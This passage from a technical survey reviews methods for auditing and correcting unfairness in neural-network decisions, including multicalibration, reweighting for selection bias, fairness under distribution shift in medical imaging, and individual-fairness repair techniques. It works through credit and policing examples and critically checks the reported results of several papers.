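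Finding the worst subgroup is also hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a learning problem that no fast method is sure to solve. Based on the same proof, an auditor can search for such a subgroup by treating the network's decisions as labels and training a simple model to predict them from the protected attributes alone. If the model picks out people whose approval rate is far from the average, that subgroup is worth investigating, but one may exist even if the model finds nothing.

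The search can also guide a correction, in a game much like the reductions method. In each round, an auditing algorithm finds the subgroup with the largest violation, and the learner trains a classifier that treats that subgroup better. Kearns and colleagues tested this on crime data for US communities, with subgroups defined by 18 protected attributes. They brought the subgroups' false positive rates close together while keeping useful accuracy, but they used simple regression models rather than neural networks.

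Someone still has to decide which kinds of subgroup to check. Any network that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it got wrong, so only a network that predicts perfectly could be fair to every possible subgroup.

### Fairness within age bands after a correction for gender

Subgroups can also be defined by features that the mitigation did not address. As part of FRAME, Krco and colleagues corrected the networks for gender, then divided the Adult test records into ten age bands of equal size and measured gender parity within each.

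Mitigation raised the ratio of approval rates from 36% to above 90% for all ages combined. In the two age bands under 26, the ratios were consistently below 50%, although the reject option did slightly better than the other methods. The overall figure alone would have hidden this. Krco and colleagues suggest that the methods failed in these bands because sex and income are most unevenly distributed there.

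The low ratios may exaggerate the problem, because ratios can mislead when both rates are low. Few people under 26 in the Adult dataset have a high income, which is the favourable prediction. An auditor should also report the difference in rates and the number of people each rate is based on. Running the base network on the same slices would show whether mitigation caused the gaps.

### Multicalibration: correcting scores for many groups at once

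Multicalibration applies calibration to a whole list of groups, which may overlap, such as women, people over fifty and women over fifty. For every group g on the list and every score v, it requires

P(Y = 1 | score = v, person in g) ≈ v.

Engineers usually reach it by post-processing a trained network's scores on held-out records:

1. Divide the scores into bands, for example ten bands each 0.1 wide.
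2. Find a group and a band in which the average score differs from the share who repaid by more than a set tolerance.
3. Shift those people's scores by the difference.
4. Repeat until no group and band exceeds the tolerance.

The corrections have to be repeated because the groups overlap, so a correction for women can disturb the scores of people over fifty. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) notes that the engineer has to store every shift and apply them all in the same order to each new person.

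Suppose 50 women over fifty have an average score of 0.60, and 37 of them, or 74%, repaid. The procedure raises their scores by 0.14. If the lender's cut-off stays at 0.65, many of them move from refusal to approval. The correction also makes the scores more accurate, reducing the average squared error for these women by 0.14², or about 0.02. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) explains that this holds for the procedure in general, so in principle, multicalibration does not have to reduce accuracy.

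Multicalibration does not equalise approval rates or error rates, and Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem shows that it generally cannot when repayment rates differ. It also relies on correct labels. Because each shift depends on group membership, two people with otherwise identical records can get different scores, which carries much the same legal risk as separate cut-offs.

### Whether multicalibration helps neural networks

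In theory, the benefit should be small. If a network's scores were too low for some recognisable group, raising them would reduce the training loss, so a large enough network should already have learned to do so. But the proofs of this assume idealised training.

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, using more than 45,000 runs on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They measured calibration error, roughly the average distance between scores and observed rates, for the worst-calibrated group. They also tried isotonic regression, a simpler correction that ignores groups and remaps everyone's scores along a single rising curve. The table shows results for three of their neural networks.

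| Data | Worst group's error, uncorrected | After multicalibration | After isotonic regression | Accuracy before and after multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care survey (tabular) | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 | 86.4% → 83.5% |
| Online comments (text) | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 | 91.5% → 91.5% |
| Product reviews (text) | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 | 86.7% → 84.8% |

On four of the five tabular datasets, multicalibration gave neural networks little or no improvement. On the fifth, US mortgage data, it reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07 for three kinds of model, including neural networks. On images and text, it helped in five of six cases. It helped most with a network that detects cancer in tissue images, reducing the worst group's error from 0.07 to 0.02.

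The table also shows why a team should try isotonic regression, the simpler correction, before multicalibration. It did better on the online comments and has no settings to tune, while multicalibration was sensitive to its settings and overfitted easily.

Like group thresholds, multicalibration needs held-out records, which leaves fewer for training. On the mortgage data, the worst group's error was lowest when Hansen and colleagues held back 40% of the training records for the correction, but accuracy was highest when they held back 10%.

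### How an earlier policy can distort a fairness correction

Testing on held-out records cannot reveal a problem that affects every record. A lender knows who repaid only among the people it approved, so if its past approvals were prejudiced against some groups, the training and test data both reflect that prejudice. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows that a correction fitted to such data can still leave those groups at a disadvantage.

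Suppose groups A and B each include 80 creditworthy applicants, with scores spread evenly from 0.2 to 1. The lender used to approve everyone in group A who scored at least 0.4, but required at least 0.7 in group B. It therefore has repayment records for 60 of the creditworthy applicants in A and only 30 of those in B.

The lender now wants equal opportunity and tests a single cut-off of 0.6 on its records. This cut-off approves 40 of the 60 creditworthy people on record in group A and all 30 in group B, so it appears to favour B. The lender therefore sets separate cut-offs that approve 80% of the creditworthy people on record in each group.

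| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy people on record | 60 | 30 |
| Cut-off that approves 80% of them | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Creditworthy applicants above the cut-off | 48 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
| True positive rate on the records | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| True positive rate among all applicants | 0.6 | 0.3 |

There is no gap in the records, but the gap among all applicants is 0.3. A single cut-off would have treated the groups' creditworthy members equally, so here the correction created the unfairness. The old policy had admitted only the strongest members of group B, which made the group look stronger in the records than it was and raised its new cut-off.

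For any correction that equalises true positive rates on the records, Kallus and Zhou prove that

gap among all applicants = Δ_A − Δ_B,

where Δ is a group's true positive rate among all applicants minus its rate on the records. In the example, this is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Both groups do worse in reality than on the records, as one would expect when a lender picks people it thinks will repay, but group B does worse by more. Kallus and Zhou call the underlying cause a disparate benefit of the doubt, because the old policy took more chances on one group than on the other.

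The direction of the error depends on how the old policy selected people. Kallus and Zhou tested this on credit-card data. When they removed the tenth of cardholders with the lowest incomes, corrections fitted to the remaining records disadvantaged younger people over a wide range of cut-offs. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, older people were disadvantaged. If past selection had depended only on group membership, for instance by approving random samples of 60% of group A and 30% of group B, the records would still represent each group fairly and the correction would work.

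### Reweighting the records, and what it requires

Kallus and Zhou's remedy is to count each record according to how many similar people are missing. When the target population is everyone who applies, the weight for a person with features x in group a is

1 / P(approved by the old policy | x, a).

Suppose the old policy had also approved one in ten of the applicants below its cut-offs. Group B's records would then contain the 30 creditworthy people who scored at least 0.7, plus 5 of the 50 who scored less. Each of those 5 would get a weight of 10, so the weighted total would be 30 + 50 = 80, the true number of creditworthy people in the group. Group A's records would contain 60 creditworthy people with a weight of 1 and 2 with a weight of 10, for the same total of 80. The lender could then calculate true positive rates from the weighted records and choose its cut-offs as usual.

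The method has three requirements:

- The lender needs information about the people its records leave out. A file of refused applications is enough, even though it contains no outcomes. If there is no such file, the lender needs another source that describes the target population, such as a census.
- Among people with the same recorded features and group, selection must be unrelated to the outcome. This fails if loan officers relied on impressions they never wrote down, or if the most creditworthy applicants took loans elsewhere.
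- The old policy must have selected at least some people of every kind. In the original example, it approved nobody in group B below 0.7, so the weight would require dividing by zero.

Even when all three hold, large weights make the result uncertain. In the example, 5 people represent 50, so one unusual borrower among them could noticeably shift group B's cut-off.

### The stop-and-frisk study

Kallus and Zhou applied this analysis to New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police could stop, question and sometimes search people on reasonable suspicion. In 2011 officers stopped about 600,000 people, and around 90% of the stops produced no evidence of a crime. The records cover only the people officers chose to stop, and the stops were concentrated in certain precincts.

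Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on data from stops for suspected weapon possession to predict whether a person was innocent. They then set cut-offs by race to decide whom the police should search. The table gives the percentage of innocent people each version would select for a search.

| Group | Equal opportunity, people stopped | Equal opportunity, city population | Equalised odds, people stopped | Equalised odds, city population |
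|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11 | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| Black | 11 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Black Hispanic | 11 | 15 | 14 | 19 |
| White Hispanic | 11 | 20 | 14 | 22 |
| Other | 11 | 16 | 14 | 17 |

Both corrections equalised the error rates among the people stopped. But in the city as a whole, the equal-opportunity correction would select innocent white Hispanic people nearly twice as often as innocent white people.

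The city figures are estimates, because Kallus and Zhou had no data on people the police did not stop. They instead weighted the stops to match the census by precinct and race. They assumed that, within each precinct and race, every other feature was distributed the same way among residents as among people stopped. Those features include officers' reasons for suspicion, such as "furtive movement", which most residents would never have prompted. The study is good evidence that fairness among people stopped does not carry over to the city, but the sizes of the gaps are less certain.

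### When a fair network moves to another hospital

A correction can also fail when the network is used on a different population, even if the training records were selected fairly. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, with and without mitigation. They then tested the networks on pooled images from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

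In Boston, ordinary networks missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Two kinds of mitigation, one that reweights groups and one that trains against an adversary, could close this gap while keeping overall performance similar.

The fairest networks in Boston were often not the fairest elsewhere. Yang and colleagues correlated the networks' gaps in Boston with their gaps elsewhere for 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute. In five of them the correlation was negative, meaning that networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere, and in three more it was positive but weak. The correlations ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs and age, to −0.50, for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race. Overall performance carried over much more reliably than fairness.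 Fairness at one hospital is therefore a poor basis for choosing a network for another, though the correlations don't measure how many points a typical gap widened.

One network, trained at Stanford to recognise healthy X-rays without any mitigation of unfairness, wrongly labelled sick men and sick women there as healthy at almost the same rate, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points. In Boston the gap was 3.2 points, to women's disadvantage. The error rate was higher there than at Stanford for both sexes, by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men.

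A likely cause is that networks rely on cues whose meaning changes between sites. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, a 2026 review, reports that networks trained at one centre often pick up local features, such as the type of scanner, and perform poorly elsewhere.

This may also explain which networks stayed fairest at new sites. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the network whose inner layers revealed least about patients' demographics led to smaller gaps at new sites than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the six training methods, an adversarial one did best. Adversarial training did badly in the benchmark of 13 methods described earlier, but that benchmark tested networks on the same kind of data they were trained on. Hiding the protected attribute may therefore be more useful when a network will be used at new sites than when it will be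 used where it was trained. The evidence on race is limited because only the Boston and Stanford collections recorded it.

### What to monitor after deployment

A group's true positive rate can also change when its population changes, even if the network and its cut-off stay the same. Suppose a lender's network approves 90% of creditworthy applicants with salaries and 50% of those who are self-employed. If a quarter of group B's creditworthy applicants are self-employed, the group's true positive rate is 80%. If layoffs raise that share to half, the rate falls to 70%.

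A hospital or lender should therefore test a network on its own recent cases before using it, and keep measuring afterwards. According to Yang and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require tests at outside sites for medical AI as of 2024. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review from 2026, still describes testing at several outside sites as the exception. The following measurements would catch most of the failures described here:

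- Track the mix of incoming people by group and by important features. This needs no outcomes, so it gives the earliest warning.
- Record each group's approval rate and error rates separately, as well as the gap. In the Stanford example, the separate rates showed that the network had become worse for everyone, which calls for a different repair from a shift between groups.
- Measure errors at the cut-off in actual use. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* points out that a summary over all cut-offs can look good while the one a clinic uses produces unequal errors. It also cites evidence that chest X-ray networks miss disease most often in overlapping subgroups, so these need their own rows.
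- Check whether scores still match outcomes within each group.
- Repeat the full set of tests whenever someone retrains the network, changes the cut-off or introduces new equipment.

Some commercial tools automate part of this. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes Amazon SageMaker Clarify, which recalculates bias measures for each period and sends an alert when the confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. The running total described earlier is better suited to detecting a small, persistent excess.

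Monitoring has the same problem that Kallus and Zhou found in training data. Once the network is in use, the lender learns about repayment only from the people it approves. It can compare approved borrowers' repayment rates across groups, but it cannot calculate true positive rates without knowing which refused applicants would have repaid. To estimate those rates, it could approve a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse, record each person's chance of selection, and weight the results accordingly. This would lead to some additional defaults. A hospital can do the equivalent at less risk by arranging follow-up examinations for a random sample of the patients the network classed as healthy.

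## Training and repairing networks to treat similar people alike

An engineer who wants a network to treat similar people alike must first define "similar". Training or repair can then protect only the pairs of people who fit that definition.

### Where the similarity measure comes from

The narrowest rule, which underlies unfairness witnesses, covers only pairs of people who are identical except for the protected attribute. A network can satisfy it and still refuse one of two applicants who differ only in their postal codes.

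Experts can widen the rule by listing differences that should not matter. If they list postal code, the network must give these two applicants the same decision, so the guarantee covers that proxy. Proxies made up of many features are harder to cover, because declaring all those features irrelevant could leave the lender with little to judge by.

Experts may also set a tolerance, for instance by treating people as alike if their working weeks differ by at most one hour. For yes/no decisions, this rule can hold for everyone only if working hours never affect the decision. If 40 hours must lead to the same decision as 41, and 41 to the same as 42, then continuing in this way, 10 hours must lead to the same decision as 80. Tolerances therefore make sense only around particular people, or as a limit on how fast scores may change.

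A third option is to learn the measure from data. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe methods that turn each record into a new list of numbers and treat people with nearby lists as alike. Some methods replace each cluster of people with one representative, so that everyone in the cluster gets the same prediction. The strength of the guarantee then depends on how well the clusters group similar people. If past discrimination shaped the features, the learned distances may separate people who are equally reliable, and treating people alike only when the method considers them similar would preserve the inequality.

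Fairness guarantees can be global, covering every possible input, or local, covering a given person and similar people. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes FairProof, which gives each applicant a certificate with the decision and a minimum level of local fairness, without revealing the network. A lender can issue these certificates only as people apply, so it has no guarantee before deployment.

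### Penalising both kinds of unfairness

The most common way to pursue group and individual fairness together is to add two penalties to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ_G × group penalty + λ_I × individual penalty.

The individual penalty adds up the differences in score between pairs of people, giving more weight to pairs who are more alike. Nine of the 16 works that Benítez-Peña and colleagues reviewed use penalties of this general kind.

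The earlier batch of four applicants shows how the weights work. Group A's applicants score 0.8 and 0.6, and group B's score 0.5 and 0.3. We assume that only the applicants scoring 0.6 and 0.5 are similar, and we ignore the prediction loss. The group penalty is the gap between the groups' mean scores, 0.3, and the individual penalty is the gap between the two similar applicants' scores, 0.1. At first, both penalties push these two applicants' scores closer together.

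Once both applicants score 0.55, the individual penalty is zero but the group gap is still 0.25. The group penalty keeps pushing the score of the applicant from A down and that of the applicant from B up, each with strength λ_G/2, while the individual penalty pushes their scores back together with strength λ_I. If λ_I is less than half of λ_G, the applicant from A ends up with a lower score than the similar applicant from B. If λ_I is larger, their scores stay equal, and the gap can close only if the remaining two applicants, who scored 0.8 and 0.3 and were not considered similar, also end up with equal scores.

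Benítez-Peña and colleagues say there is little guidance on choosing the weights. An engineer who tries five values for each of the two weights has to train 25 networks.

### FairVIC: group and individual results side by side

Barker, Bethell and Kazakov (2025), in *Learning Fairer Representations with FairVIC*, use a loss of this kind with four weights that add up to 1. One weight applies to accuracy and the others to these terms:

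- The invariance term is the average squared change in a person's score when their protected attribute is swapped. It targets individual fairness.
- The covariance term targets group fairness. It grows as the scores of people in the advantaged group move away from the average score of the whole batch.
- The variance term keeps the network's inner representation varied, so that it does not collapse to something as simple as group membership.

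The covariance term is cruder than an actual covariance. If each group consists of one person scoring 0.9 and one scoring 0.1, there is no gap between the groups, but the term is still positive. It pulls the advantaged group's high scores down and its low scores up, regardless of who would repay.

The table compares an ordinary network, one trained mainly on invariance (weight 0.9), and one trained with all the terms and most weight on covariance. The gaps are in percentage points. The last column gives the average change in accuracy, F1 and four group fairness measures when Barker and colleagues swapped everyone's protected attribute.

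| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap | Change after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 84.4% | 21.7 | 13.3 | 0.009 |
| Adult, mainly invariance | 81.5% | 8.1 | 4.4 | 0.006 |
| Adult, all terms | 82.8% | 0.9 | 29.9 | 0.016 |
| COMPAS, ordinary | 66.2% | 29.4 | 32.8 | 0.029 |
| COMPAS, mainly invariance | 65.7% | 24.4 | 26.2 | 0.005 |
| COMPAS, all terms | 65.0% | 6.0 | 9.8 | 0.033 |
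| German Credit, ordinary | 72.6% | 22.2 | 22.3 | 0.028 |
| German Credit, mainly invariance | 71.7% | 6.0 | 13.7 | 0.011 |
| German Credit, all terms | 72.5% | 0.2 | 14.4 | 0.006 |

Barker and colleagues' figures do not support the improvements of about 70% that they report on all their fairness measures. With all the terms included, the parity gap nearly vanished on Adult, but the equalised-odds gap more than doubled. They also write that individual fairness improved even with a low weight on invariance, but the change after a swap shrank only on German Credit, which is too noisy to prove much. It grew on Adult and COMPAS, though by little compared with the variation between runs.

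The network trained mainly on invariance did better on the individual measure in all three datasets, and its group gaps also shrank. On Adult, the gap in percentage points appears to have shrunk mainly because favourable predictions became rare for everyone. The averages imply that the rate of favourable predictions fell from roughly 30% to 12% for men and from 9% to 4% for women. The ratio of women's rate to men's hardly moved, from 0.29 to 0.32, while F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.43.

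The two aims conflicted on COMPAS. With a weight of 0.45 on covariance, the parity gap was 5 points when another 0.45 went to variance and 20 points when it went to invariance. This is probably because a network with race as an input can close the gap by scoring otherwise identical records differently by race, which the invariance term prevents. On Adult, the gap was below 2 points with either weighting.

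Changes in summary measures are also a weak test of individual fairness, because decisions that flip in opposite directions can cancel out. The apparently large gain on the CelebA photographs, where the average change after a swap fell from 0.46 to 0.10, is misleading because this figure mostly reflects the gap between groups. For the ordinary network, swapping the attribute turned a parity gap of −0.47 into +0.47 and barely affected accuracy, which is what would happen if the predictions stayed the same and men and women exchanged labels.

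The invariance term does not address proxies, but the covariance term can reduce the network's use of them. On Adult, the importance of the "relationship" feature fell by about a third and that of sex by half. Neither term guarantees anything about how the network will treat a particular person.

### Repairing a network until its bounds show equal treatment

Retraining on cases found by ADF or EIDIG still leaves some discriminatory cases, partly because it corrects individual examples. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ProF, a method that handles all versions of a person at once. It uses interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values.

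Their example is a network with a protected feature x₁ between 0 and 8 and another feature x₂ between −1 and 1. Two hidden neurons compute x₁ + 6x₂ and x₁ − 6x₂, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. The network's output is

y = 1 − 0.1 × (sum of the two neurons' outputs),

and it approves anyone for whom y is at least 0. A person at (4, 0) gets 0.2 and is approved, but a copy at (8, 0) gets −0.6 and is refused.

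To bound the output for everyone in these ranges, ProF first calculates that each neuron's result lies between −6 and 14, so its output lies between 0 and 14. The value of y must then lie between 1 − 0.1 × 28 = −1.8 and 1. These bounds include every possible value of y, but they are too wide because no one can bring both neurons to 14 at once. The lowest value anyone can get is −0.6.

The repair has two steps:

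1. Adjust every layer except the last so that the ranges entering the last layer become narrower for each of 100 chosen people. An ordinary prediction loss on up to 500 training records limits the damage to accuracy.
2. Change the last layer as little as possible so that, for each of these people, the whole range of y lies on one side of the cut-off. A solver chooses the side.

For the second step, ProF uses tighter bounds that account for how the neurons depend on the same features. In the example, these bounds put the sum of the two outputs at no more than 19.6, instead of 28. Changing the last layer's weights from −0.1 to −0.051 is then enough to approve everyone in the range, whereas the wider bounds would require changing them to −0.036.

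Ma and colleagues tested ProF on small networks from earlier verification studies. The table gives the share of people in each full dataset for whom the network's decision depends on the protected attribute.

| Dataset and attribute | Share affected, before | Share affected, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, age | 44.9% | 0.5% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| COMPAS, race | 8.8% | 0% | 73.9% | 72.5% |
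| Adult, age | 21.6% | 0.8% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Adult, race | 4.2% | 1.5% | 85.2% | 82.1% |
| Adult, sex | 2.7% | 0.8% | 85.2% | 82.5% |
| German Credit, age | 2.9% | 0% | 72.7% | 69.7% |
| Bank marketing, age | 1.1% | 0.3% | 89.5% | 89.4% |

Over all nine tasks, ProF reduced the average share affected from 10.6% to 0.4% and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. The simplest alternative tested, fine-tuning on records with the attribute swapped, reduced the share to 4.1% and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. A repair with ProF took 18 seconds on average.

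The proof covers only the 100 chosen people and their neighbours. The low rates measured for everyone else are encouraging but not guaranteed. After the repair, four search tools found on average between 5% and 16% as many discriminatory cases as before, but one tool still found 74% as many for race on Adult.

Ma and colleagues report no group measures. The method could shrink or widen the gap between groups, because the solver accepts a network whether it approves every version of a person or refuses every version.

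The comparison also leaves out the simple fix described earlier, setting the weights on the protected attribute to zero, which works for every input. ProF has a clearer advantage when the similarity measure includes a tolerance, because zeroing those weights does not protect people who also differ slightly in other features. With tolerances on one extra feature, such as one hour of work per week, ProF cut the average share affected from 6.7% to 0.5%. ProF covers a proxy only if the measure includes it, and only within the chosen tolerance.

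### Starting fair and staying fair during training

*Correct-By-Construction*, by Ruihan Zhang and Jun Sun, aims for a guarantee that covers every input. Training starts from a network that a verifier, Fairify, has already proved fair. The network's weights are random but tiny, so the protected attribute has almost no effect on its output. Fairify certified such starting networks for six datasets, taking between 2 and 38 minutes for each. On Adult, the starting network was 75.4% accurate, about the same as predicting a low income for everybody. For an ordinary trained network on the same data, Fairify checked only 21 of 16,000 input regions in three hours.

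To keep the network fair as it learns, Zhang and Sun borrow randomised response, a technique that surveys use for sensitive questions. Each time training uses a record, it keeps the true protected attribute with probability

e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1),

where k is the number of possible values, and otherwise substitutes another value at random. With two values, γ = 0 amounts to a coin toss and γ = 1 keeps the truth 73% of the time. Zhang and Sun choose γ so that updates that would make the network depend on the attribute cancel out on average.

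Cancelling on average does not guarantee cancelling in every batch. If a coin toss picks the value for each record in a batch of 64, the two values appear equally often in only about one batch in ten. Larger batches reduce what is left uncancelled, but even a small remainder can change the decision for someone right at the cut-off. Under the central theorem, the network is therefore only "expected" to be fair after an update. The paper's further claim that every network trained this way is guaranteed to be fair does not follow from this theorem. Running a verifier on the finished network could show whether it is fair, but this may be slow.

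Zhang and Sun tested the finished networks by swapping the protected attribute of every person in the test data.

| Dataset and attribute | Decisions unchanged, ordinary training | Decisions unchanged, fair training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 96.4% | 100% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Bank marketing, age | 84.2% | 100% | 89.0% | 88.5% |
| German Credit, age | 88.5% | 100% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
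| COMPAS, race | 90.1% | 100% | 72.5% | 67.8% |
| Health claims, sex | 64.1% | 100% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Law students, sex | 25.6% | 100% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average over nine tasks, with the largest drop on COMPAS. Training on Adult took only 2% longer than usual. The method also ran on a network with 8.4 million weights, far larger than solvers can usually check.

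These results would be more convincing if Zhang and Sun had compared them with those of a network trained without the protected attribute, which automatically scores 100% on this test. When γ is 0, the attribute is pure noise during training, so it doesn't help the network make predictions, and the trained network should behave much like one trained without it.

The method therefore does nothing about proxies. The paper reports no group measures, but the gaps between groups are likely to resemble those of a network that does not use the attribute, which can be large. Guaranteeing a limit on these gaps requires a different design, such as the network layer in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026). That layer does not address how similar individuals are treated.

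### Choosing whose decisions to change after training

A lender that cannot retrain or edit its network can still choose carefully whose decisions to change. Any ten extra approvals in group B raise its approval rate by the same amount, so a group target leaves that choice open. Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Bias Mitigation Post-Processing for Individual and Group Fairness*, use it to help people whom the protected attribute has put at a disadvantage:

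1. Score each held-out member of the disadvantaged group twice, once as they are and once as a member of the other group.
2. Mark the people whose score would rise most. Choose how many to mark so that the ratio of the groups' approval rates ends up between 0.8 and 1.25.
3. Train a small model to recognise marked people from their other features.
4. When this model flags a new applicant from the disadvantaged group, give them the decision they would have received in the other group. Leave all other decisions unchanged.

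If the cut-off is 0.5, a woman who scores 0.45 but would score 0.56 as a man gets a loan if the model flags her. A woman who scores 0.30 and would score 0.35 as a man is still refused. The method needs no repayment records, and nobody in the advantaged group loses an approval.

The small model saves money if a vendor charges per score and there are many versions of each person to check. It also makes mistakes. Its balanced accuracy was above 85% when the main classifier was a logistic regression and at least about 80% when it was a random forest.

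Lohia and colleagues compared their method with the reject option and equalised-odds post-processing on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, with two protected attributes each. None of the classifiers was a neural network. Only their method consistently improved both the ratio of approval rates and the share of people whose decision depends on the protected attribute, and accuracy stayed close to the original. The other two methods sometimes increased that share. The reject option did better on the approval ratio in five of the six tasks, so protecting individuals meant giving up some group parity.

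The method cannot correct unfairness that comes from proxies. If the network does not take the protected attribute as an input, both scores in step 1 are identical and the method marks nobody, however large the gap between the groups. The method also needs the attribute at decision time, which raises the same legal problem as separate cut-offs. The smoother lotteries and averaged models described earlier deal with sudden jumps and chance, not with decisions that the attribute changed.

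*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (Jain, Reddy and Ghosh, 2019) applies a similar idea to corrections that lower some scores in the advantaged group. These corrections often choose at random whose scores to lower. The paper instead proposes choosing with SHAP values, which divide a person's score into contributions from each feature. In its example, two people both score 0.9, but race contributes 0.3 and income 0.1 to the first person's score, while race contributes 0.1 and income 0.3 to the second's. The method would lower the first person's score because race contributed more to it.

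Unlike a lottery, this gives the person who loses out a reason. But the reason is only as good as the division into contributions. If the second person's income is a product of discrimination, the method counts that advantage as merit.
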